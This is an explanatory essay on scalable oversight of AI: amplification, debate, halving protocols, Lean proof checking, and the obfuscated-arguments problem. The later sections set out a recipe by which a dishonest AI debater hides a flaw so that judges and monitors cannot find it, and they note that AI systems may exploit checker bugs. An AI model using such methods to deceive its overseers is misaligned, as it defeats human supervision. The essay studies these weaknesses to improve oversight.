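# Why checking a plan step by step differs from checking an argument step by step

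## What does it mean to check an argument or a plan in parts?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. Several of its best-known proposals use checking in parts, which means splitting a large argument or plan into pieces, judging some or all of them, and using those verdicts to reach a verdict on the whole. A leaf is a piece small enough to judge without splitting it further. The combination rule determines what the verdicts on the pieces imply for the whole. If the rule is that all pieces must hold, one bad piece makes the whole fail, but under a majority rule the whole may still pass with a few bad pieces.

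Auditors and referees have long checked work in parts, by opening a sample of invoices or going through a proof line by line. Supervisors of AI systems have a greater need to do this, because they more often can't check the whole.

### Why split the work at all

Some work is too hard to judge in one piece. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call certain tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge someone else's attempt. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A policy's results would eventually show whether it was good, but a training method that waits several years for feedback learns very slowly. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), add that a question may require more specialised fields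 than any one person has mastered, and that an advanced system may give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot.

Research projects are an example of this. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, imagine an AI agent that carries out a study in quantitative social science. A reader of the finished paper cannot see whether the agent computed hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then wrote up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the whole output, but could probably judge many of the individual decisions in it.

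Volume is another reason to check only parts of the work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief wanted AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The rate at which developers later reverted changes stayed flat, so the study does not show a collapse in quality, but it does show human attention running short. That makes it attractive to have the judge check a few well-chosen pieces, even when the judge could have understood all of them.

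### Amplification and debate

In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into subquestions that copies of an AI system answer. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The person asks different copies which design would be more useful, which would cost more, and what could go wrong. Each of these questions splits further. The cost question, for example, leads to one about construction costs, and then to a search for comparable projects and their prices. The person then weighs the answers against each other, which requires value judgments as well as facts.

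The AI system learns to predict the answers that the person and the copies reach together, so the next set of copies is slightly better, and the person can use those to answer slightly harder questions. This assumes that a person who coordinates several copies does better than one copy alone. In the 2018 experiments, the system learned five algorithmic tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network, but a hand-written program split up the tasks instead of a person. The experiments are therefore evidence that the training loop can work, but they don't show whether people can split messy real questions.

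Debate starts from the same tree of questions but examines fewer of them. Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, and each can attack a part of the other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, illustrate this with the question of where to go on vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who may have known nothing about passports, now has to decide a small factual question.

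Suppose two debaters argue about a trip and neither mentions jet lag or the price of flights. The judge can accept these omissions if a skilled opponent would have raised either point had it been enough to win. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained this idea using a tree in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. One debater has a tree of claims in mind, and the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent ends up at a sound leaf, the judge has reason to trust the rest of the tree without having looked at it. Debate follows a single path through the tree, while amplification gets answers along every branch.

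A theoretical result supports the optimism. Irving and colleagues point out that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, even though the judge can do only quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. As far as anyone knows, it is much larger than the class of problems whose answers the judge could check alone.

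With real debaters and judges, the proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiment. In their own small test, a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two debaters, one honest and one not, took turns choosing them.

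Eight years later, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They had two copies of a strong model debate scientific and technological topics that most of the public knows little about, and arranged for roughly half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy, in which a single AI expert argues for one answer, did not help. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly did not improve by a comparable amount, and some got worse.

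So debate helped people, although 57.6% is a weak result. Irving and Askell had guessed that debate would work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it, but we can't tell from these mixed results where such a threshold might lie. Even with better judges, a dishonest debater can still build an obfuscated argument, in which both sides know that some step is wrong but neither can find it.

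### The halving method

Checking in parts works most cleanly when the dispute is about a deterministic computation, a process in which each state follows from the one before by a fixed rule. Irving and colleagues describe how to debate one. One debater, Alice, claims to know the state that the computation reaches after *n* steps, and the other, Bob, says she is wrong. The judge knows the starting state and the rule, and has time to carry out one step but nowhere near *n* of them.

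Alice must state the result after *n* steps and after *n*/2. If her final state is wrong, Bob compares her midpoint with the true one. He names the first half if her midpoint is wrong and the second half if it is right. Either way, the stretch still in dispute begins with a correct state, ends with a false one, and is half as long as before. Alice then states the midpoint of that stretch, Bob names a half, and they repeat this until the stretch is a single step. The judge carries out that step and sees who was right.

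If *n* = 1,024, ten rounds of halving reduce the dispute to a single step, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose Alice makes a mistake at step 700 and every state from there on is wrong. Her state after 512 steps is correct, so Bob names the second half. Her state after 768 steps is wrong, so he names steps 513 to 768. Her state after 640 steps is correct, so he names steps 641 to 768. After the tenth round, only step 700 is left. If Alice had made no mistake, the judge would have arrived at a correct step whichever halves Bob named.

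Doubling the length of the computation adds just one round, so a computation of about a million steps takes twenty.

The idea is older than AI debate. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol for a weak computer that hands its work to several powerful ones. The weak computer gets the right answer as long as at least one of the others is honest, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the amount of work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this to the training of AI models. When two companies run the same training program and report different results, a referee finds the first training step where their runs differ, narrows the dispute to one operation inside that step, and reruns only that operation.

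Much of the effort in *Verde* went into making two honest companies agree. Different chips may add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently, so honest runs can diverge. The team wrote a software library that fixes the order of the additions. Halving requires one correct state at every point for the two sides to disagree about, so the simple version fails if random events enter the process.

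*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate without rounds. Alice writes out every intermediate value of the computation, Bob points to one place where he says she went wrong, and the judge looks only there. For a circuit (a network of simple logical operations, or gates) of size *s*, the judge needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For 1,024 gates, that is 13 bits: ten to learn where Bob is pointing, one for the disputed value and two for the values that feed into it. Alice has to write much more than in the halving game, but this adds little to what the judge has to read.

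### From premises to actions

Halving works because steps that are all correct cannot produce a wrong final state. If the final state is wrong, at least one step contains an error, and the search narrows down to it. Valid arguments have the same property. An argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false while all its premises are true, so when a valid argument has a false conclusion, anyone checking it in parts can be sure that at least one premise is false.

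Suppose someone argues that every nurse on ward 6 has a login for the new records system, that Dana is a nurse on ward 6, and that Dana therefore has a login. If Dana doesn't have one, then either some nurse on the ward lacks a login or Dana is not a nurse there. Checking both premises will find the error, whichever premise came first. Similarly, if an argument goes by a majority of the evidence and reaches a false conclusion, enough of the verdicts must have been wrong to change the result.

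The steps of a plan are actions, which are neither true nor false. People can carry them out well or badly, but they ultimately judge the outcome. Some designs for AI systems make the plan a separate object for inspection. Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an open agency model in which some systems propose plans, others help evaluate them, and others carry out the chosen plan in increments. The evaluators see the plan before anyone acts on it, and going through it step by step is a natural way to check it.

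Take a hospital that wants to move its patient records to a new computer system. Its plan has five steps:

1. Copy the records to the new system.
2. Close the old system to new entries.
3. Transfer the entries made since the copy.
4. Switch the wards over to the new system.
5. Erase the old disks.

The hospital wants every entry to end up in the new system and no patient data to remain on the old disks. Suppose the copy made at 8 p.m. contains 200,000 entries, and the wards add 300 more to the old system before it closes at midnight. Step 3 moves those 300, so the new system holds all 200,300 entries and erasing the old disks loses nothing.

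If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, the staff transfer the 240 entries made since the copy at eleven o'clock, then close the old system at midnight. By then the wards have added another 60 entries. When the wards switch over and the staff erase the disks, those 60 entries are lost, perhaps including a dose given or an allergy noted.

The wording of each step is unchanged, and the staff carried out every step correctly. At eleven o'clock they did transfer all the entries made since the copy. A reviewer who judges the five steps one at a time, ignoring their order, reads the same five sentences in both plans and will reach the same verdicts. No rule that combines those verdicts alone can approve one plan and reject the other, even though one is sound and the other destroys records.

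Real migrations have to deal with this. In NHS Digital's guide for medical practices that change their records system, the chapter *Final data production and cutover* requires staff to log off before the final data extraction begins. According to another chapter, *Planning for cutover*, entries made in the old system during the changeover will not migrate, so staff must keep a record of them and re-enter them later.

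The difference between plans and arguments is less absolute than it first looks, because a plan comes with a claim that if the staff take these steps in this order, no entry will be lost. Once the premises for that claim are spelled out fully enough to make a valid argument, the guarantee returns that if the claim is false, so is one of the premises. But in the swapped plan, the false premise is that nobody makes an entry between the transfer and the closing of the old system. That premise is not among the five steps, so a reviewer can check it only if somebody has thought to write it down.

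## How well does checking in parts work for very long mathematical proofs?

In the hospital's swapped plan, nobody had written down the premise that failed. A mathematician can, at least in principle, write down every premise a proof uses. The combination rule is also simple, since a proof stands only if every step holds. Long proofs are therefore the most favourable case for checking in parts, and mathematicians have practised it for decades. Even so, their record with the longest proofs has serious gaps.

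### Referees and the longest proofs

Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists all of them, in 18 infinite families and 26 sporadic groups that fit no family. Its proof takes up about 15,000 pages, though Scientific American reports that some people put it closer to 10,000. It is spread across hundreds of journal articles by more than 100 authors.

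Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but one large case, the quasithin groups, depended on a long manuscript that its author had neither finished nor published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004. Their proof of that case took 1,221 pages, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026)). Mathematicians had therefore been citing the theorem for two decades without a complete proof. Referees who judge one article at a time can approve every article without noticing that the articles together leave out a case. Remmert and Waldecker, in *Big mathematics*, treat trust and consensus as part of the history of this proof, and the quasithin gap shows how much mathematicians relied on both.

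Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was much shorter but strained its referees more. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. The proof Hales announced in 1998 had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

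The referees' figure of 99% is hard to interpret. It was their overall impression after checking as much as they could stand to. It was not based on finding one error in a hundred steps, and they had no similar proofs on which to test their confidence. Hales responded by organising a formal proof that a computer could check in full, and the team finished it in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

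Refereeing can also work as it should. Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, and several mathematicians began to check it. According to the AI company Anthropic, two months into the checking, one of them asked Wiles a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair it, first alone and then with Richard Taylor.

### A dispute over one step

The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that share no prime factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. Let *d* be the product of the distinct primes that divide any of the three. In 1 + 8 = 9, those primes are 2 and 3, so *d* is 6, which is smaller than *c*. The conjecture is that *c* is rarely much larger than *d*: for every ε > 0, only finitely many triples have a *c* larger than *d* raised to the power 1 + ε.

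In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released four papers, totaling over 500 pages, that were meant to prove the ABC conjecture. Few mathematicians could follow them. O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that an argument counts as a proof only once it can convince other mathematicians, and that convincing them is the author's job.

Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto in March 2018 going through the argument with Mochizuki. They objected to a single step, the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Mochizuki's argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects. Scholze and Stix treated copies as identical where they thought this harmless, and found that the inequality Mochizuki needed no longer followed. Mochizuki replied that the copies must stay distinct and that Scholze and Stix had simplified his theory into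 a different one. The journal of Mochizuki's institute published the papers in 2021, but this did not settle the dispute.

Here two capable sides narrowed hundreds of pages down to one corollary, as a debate is supposed to do. But no outside judge could decide the corollary directly, so it was not a leaf. The two sides disagreed about what the step meant, so they could not agree on a smaller step to examine next. A formal version would require its author to resolve this by stating exactly which copies are the same. A June 2026 list of projects from the makers of the proof-checking program Lean includes Mochizuki's theory but does not mark it as completed.

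### How a proof checker works

A proof checker compares each line of a proof with a fixed set of rules. Suppose line 12 reads "*n* is even" and line 15 reads "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even". Line 16 reads "*n*² is even" and cites lines 12 and 15 and the rule that Q follows from P and "if P then Q". The checker confirms that the two cited lines fit this pattern and accepts line 16. It would do the same if "even" were a nonsense word. If line 16 cited line 14 by mistake, the lines would not fit the pattern and the checker would reject the proof.

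Lean uses a richer set of rules, but the principle is the same. Its core program, the kernel, checks every inference. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter if the person or AI system that found it guessed along the way. Mathematicians can also build on earlier work by citing any of the nearly 300,000 theorems in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

Checking each leaf takes little computation, so nobody has to choose which ones to check. Suppose one theorem in a proof of 30,000 is wrong. A referee who has time to read 1,000 of them, picked at random, has about a 3% chance of finding it. Lean checks all 30,000, so it doesn't need a skilled opponent to point out the weak spot, the way a judge in a debate does.

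The software that applies the rules can have bugs, however. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in number theory. Lean accepted it, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a missing check in Lean's kernel on one kind of definition. A second, independently written checker included that check, but a week-old version of it accepted the disproof too because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers released a fix one hour after they received the report. The false proof needed two separate bugs to pass both checkers, so independent checkers still offer good protection. But an AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept is more likely to find such a combination than a mathematician who is trying to prove a theorem.

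### From work-years to days

Until recently, the main work was rewriting a proof so that a computer could read it. A formal proof has to include the steps that papers skip as obvious and the centuries of earlier results they rely on. In a Lean community discussion (2024), one contributor thought it hopeless to ask people to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, because the proof is so long, but guessed that AI might soon do a decent job of it.

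The first case was Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of agents running its model Claude had written in 11 days. The agents produced 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses some 29,500. The proof's companion document, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, says that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

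The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the laboratory behind it, says the platform keeps a unified tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent working on one theorem needs only the statements below it in the tree, which other agents can prove later or at the same time. Before work began on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones. Lean would have kept any false statements out of the final proof anyway, but the early checks saved the agents from wasting days trying to prove them.

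On October 26 the company Axiom Math announced that it had done the same for the classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues on the project's website, counts 2.05 million declarations and 715 papers and books. Nine days later the company released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry.

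Nobody will read these proofs in full. At ten seconds a line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, the Fermat proof would take one person about 18 years to read, and the classification about 60.

The work on the classification also checks how well the human referees did. Most of the problems the agents found in the published papers were small, such as typos, mistakes in tables and missing hypotheses. Axiom also reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that its team had to resolve, or roughly one for every 440 pages of the original proof.

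The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. Walter's 1986 proof relied on the claim that a certain class of groups was closed, meaning roughly that particular constructions never produce a group outside it. According to Huxiu, the claim is false, and the group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample. Axiom's team worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem.

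The published proof was wrong, but the theorem was true, as Cook (2026) points out in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. A false step invalidates a proof but doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Group theorists had other reasons to trust their list, including that decades of searching had not turned up a twenty-seventh sporadic group. Human refereeing did well if the test is whether mathematicians ended up believing something true, but it failed the stricter test that every step must hold, since nobody noticed the error for 40 years.

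### What people still have to check

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and leave people to manage it.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example in the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is not equal to *c*ⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Asher's *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (2026) quotes the version that Anthropic's agents proved, which requires *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than zero.

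Buzzard's mistake would have been found quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes a statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had typed "*a* is less than 0" instead of "*a* is greater than 0", the theorem would be vacuously true, because no natural number is less than 0. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two, but that proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

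A careful reader can confirm in a minute that the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is right. Anthropic's team also used a program to confirm that their statement matched the one already in Mathlib. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check, because it mentions all 26 sporadic groups and Mathlib does not yet define most of them. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which an AI system wrote. In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents managed to prove it.

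That evidence is good, but it can't rule out extra groups on the list. If a faulty definition had left off the Monster (the largest sporadic group), the theorem would have been false and the agents could not have proved it. But a definition that let extra groups onto the list would have made the theorem easier to prove. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a separate effort to formalize parts of the classification, guards against this in one theorem, its version of the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which it proves in both directions: every simple group with a certain property is on a list, and every group on the list has the property. A spurious entry would make the second half false.

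Sometimes the checked statement differs from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of those, the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

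The Lean community's checklist *Did you prove it?* tells readers to confirm that Lean compiles the file containing the main theorem and that the proof uses only the standard axioms. Without the second check, an author could add the theorem itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line.

Intermediate statements matter less than the final theorem. Asher compared parts of the Fermat proof with the papers it follows and found that some results cover only the special cases the argument needs. None of the differences he looked into was an error. Anyone who wants only Fermat's Last Theorem can ignore these differences, but a mathematician who wants to reuse an intermediate theorem has to read exactly what it states.

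### A judge who does not know the subject

Checking a proof in Lean requires no understanding of the proof's subject. Irving and colleagues asked whether a person could check proofs in a similar way with the help of two debaters. They imagine a proof thousands of pages long in a field that the judge has never studied. Alice says the proof's first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows trivially from Theorem 14.2 and Definition 17.6. The judge understands almost none of these words, so the debaters continue until they reach an inference that the judge can follow by its form alone.

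Their example of such an inference comes from category theory. The free functor from sets to groups is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor; forgetful functors are unique; left adjoints are unique; so the free functor from sets to groups is unique. If Alice accepts the first three statements and calls the fourth a lie, a judge who knows basic mathematics but no category theory can still rule against her.

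By claiming that a mistake is the first one, Alice accepts everything before it. Bob can then rely on all the earlier results, and the dispute has to get smaller. If she were free to object to anything, she could drop Lemma 23.8 when Bob defended it and attack Theorem 14.2, then something earlier still, until the debate ran out of time.

Irving and colleagues expected this account to leave readers uneasy. They did not know whether people are good at checking inferences that contain words they don't understand, or whether a debater could hide a flaw that the other would miss. They also worried that a judge might follow each part of a long debate but fail to understand the whole.

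Their own example shows that the first worry is reasonable. A specialist would say that left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, so two of them can differ in ways that don't matter to the theory. The inference is still valid if "unique" has this looser meaning throughout. A judge who is new to the subject cannot tell whether it does, and a dishonest debater could use a word in one sense in the premises and in another in the conclusion. Lean avoids the problem because the author has to define every word, and the kernel applies that definition everywhere.

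People have come close to the judge's position in practice. Scholze said he had "small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to the Lean project, the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections. But they were all capable mathematicians, and they relied on Lean's kernel rather than a debater to check whether each step was sound.

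The thought experiment also assumes that Alice can find the mistake. The reviewer of Wiles's proof found its mistake in two months, but the false claim in Walter's proof stood for four decades in a field full of experts. If neither debater can find the flaw, the judge's ability to check small inferences does not help.

### Why proofs suit this method

Lean can check every smallest step because people agree on the rules before anyone writes the proof. Elsewhere, the rules are fixed to varying degrees. Referees broadly agree on what counts as an adequate step, but one will accept "this follows trivially" where another asks for a page of detail. In the dispute over the claimed proof of the abc conjecture, mathematicians lacked even that broad agreement.

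Adding steps to a proof also cannot make its earlier steps false. Lemma 4 still holds after someone proves Lemma 9 or uses Lemma 4 a thousand times. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic, because adding premises never invalidates a conclusion. For this reason, dozens of agents can work on the same proof at once, and a mathematician can use a theorem from Mathlib without understanding its proof. This property holds for every valid deduction, on paper or in Lean, as long as the definitions stay the same. When someone changes a definition, Lean can show which later results need to be rechecked.

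Finally, anyone can go back to a step later and find it unchanged. Walter's claim had the same counterexample in 2026 as in 1986, and the delay made it no harder to find. The resources needed to recheck a proof vary. When Buzzard tried to run the Fermat proof through Lean, his own computer soon ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A proof on paper can become harder to recheck over time, even though the text stays the same, because the few specialists who understand it retire or die.

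## What is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and how far has it been solved?

When researchers first tried debate with people on hard questions, they encountered many arguments whose flaw neither debater could find. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated arguments problem. The halving method requires Bob to know which half of an argument to pursue. When the argument is obfuscated, he knows that Alice's conclusion is false but can't tell which half contains the mistake.

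### The physics experiments

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. The researchers wanted judges who would pay attention but could not work out the answers alone. Online workers judged badly at first, so the researchers gave applicants a short test and accepted those who got all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

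The early debates failed because dishonest debaters dodged questions, or kept raising the same one so that the debate never reached a leaf. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop this. To prevent repetition, for example, they made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next.

None of the changes eliminated obfuscated arguments. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build one for every physics question they had been studying. They drew the arguments as trees, and when an argument was dishonest, the early branches gave no clue about which half contained the mistake. The only evident way to find it was to look at every claim.

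Honest arguments were hard to defend too. Some argument trees had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. In those trees, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Their account is qualitative and gives no rate at which judges were fooled, and they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. It is good evidence that skilled people can build such arguments about physics, but it doesn't show how often AI systems would do so or whether the honest debaters could have argued better.

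### A number with hidden factors

The standard example comes from number theory. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, which nobody has published. Two debaters, Honest and Dishonest, argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

Honest can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. If *n* is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. For *n* = 15, 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. The calculation doesn't use the factors 3 and 5. Computers can run such tests quickly on very large numbers, and Honest can back up the result with a proof that the test is reliable.

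Dishonest picks a number X and claims first that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and second that it has none above X. Honest knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, because Dishonest chose X so that each is equally likely to be false. If Honest could always tell which range contained a factor, Honest could quickly factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving that range.

So Honest has to guess. Dishonest then splits the chosen range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves. After enough rounds there are a million ranges, at most two of which contain a factor. A judge who checks one of the million will almost certainly find that Dishonest was right about it.

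Dishonest can also copy Honest's complaint and say that some step in the proof of the primality test must be wrong, but that it is impossible to say which. The judge now has two long arguments, each with an opponent who insists it contains a flaw somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Honest could explain that errors in the proof of a primality test are much easier to find than factors of a huge number. If nobody finds an error, that is good evidence that the proof is sound, but if nobody finds a factor, that is no evidence that there isn't one. In the physics debates, they saw no such difference between the honest and the dishonest arguments. The difference isn't always present in mathematics either, since Walter's false claim about finite groups passed as correct for four decades.

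### A recipe for hiding a flaw

Barnes and Christiano give a general method for building obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater starts with the answer they want to defend and looks for a related subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and should be substantial enough to lend real support to the answer if the judge accepts it when it is false. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make the answer easy to defend.

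The method can be followed exactly in formal logic, where "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement, F. She picks a statement A that neither side can settle, then claims that A is true and that if A, then F. Exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. She defends the first claim in the same way, using another unsettled statement, B, and the second using C, which gives four leaves.

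| Leaf | False only when |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If (if B, then A), then A | A is false and B is false |
| If C, then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is true |
| If (if C, then (if A, then F)), then (if A, then F) | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one leaf is false, whichever of A, B and C are true. If each statement is as uncertain as a coin toss, the false leaf is equally likely to be any of the four. Twenty rounds of splitting produce about a million leaves, and still only one is false. With the halving method, Bob could find an error among a million steps in twenty rounds. Here he has to guess at each round, so his chance of reaching the false leaf is about one in a million.

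### Which arguments can a judge trust?

Every step the judge checks is correct when the argument is honest, and almost every one is correct when it is dishonest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would have found a flaw if there were one. Random checks would find a flaw when the argument is small enough to search, or when its conclusion could be false only if many of its steps were false.

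If one of a million leaves is false, 1,000 random checks have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. If the conclusion could be false only when a tenth of the leaves are false, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of finding a false leaf.

This is far less than the original theory offered, in which debate between unlimited debaters could settle every problem in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano expect debate between limited debaters to reach only MA, roughly the class of problems whose answers have a proof short enough for the debaters to write out and the judge to check, with some allowance for chance. Amplification has a similar weakness, because a person may split a question into subquestions that the AI system cannot answer.

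Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions have no justification that is either small or robust enough. Experts often know things for reasons they can't explain. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may correctly sense that an approach will get messy, but she can't turn that feeling into steps a layperson could verify.

### Writing everything out

In 2024, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate, which avoids the problem by having every step written out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates it with the question of whether caffeine helps college students learn. An AI system searches for studies, discards those with clear methodological flaws and analyses the rest. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a human judgement, so the system has to predict what an expert would say about each study. It writes down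 these predictions along with all its other steps. A second system picks out one step as wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone.

The honest opponent can find the error by predicting the judge's verdict on each step of the transcript, which takes about as much work as the original task. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task.

Alice's trick with RSA-2048 fails under these rules, because she would have to write out up to about 10³⁰⁸ divisions to show step by step that no range contains a factor.

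Honest debaters can run into the same limit. As in *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge has little to read, but writing the transcript takes a lot of work. An AI system may answer a question in a few steps, using shortcuts it learned from a huge amount of text, even though an argument that a person could judge would be too long to write.

Alice can write less by expanding only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that an AI system can follow, and each would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full transcript would have a million steps. If Bob disputes one of the 1,000 and Alice expands only that one, she writes 2,000. But if neither of them knows which step is wrong, Bob has to ask about all of them, and Alice has to write the full million.

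*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also explores a way for Bob to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. He picks two primes, gives their product to a fresh copy of Alice, and asks whether a certain range contains a factor. If she wrongly says it doesn't, he shows her the factor. This works only if Bob can make questions that he knows the answers to and that Alice can't tell from the real ones. With some cryptographic puzzles he can't, because planting a solution is as hard as finding one. In May 2025, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still listed a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needed.

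### Putting probabilities on the pieces

A month later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposed a debate in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into pieces. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each piece is to be true. Alice then picks a piece and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that piece. At the end, the judge decides whether the last piece is true. Alice's score goes up by the size of Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and down by that amount if she didn't.

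Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She splits the possible divisors up to its square root into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that exactly one range contains the smaller prime factor. He doesn't know which, so he gives each of her ten claims a 90% chance of being true.

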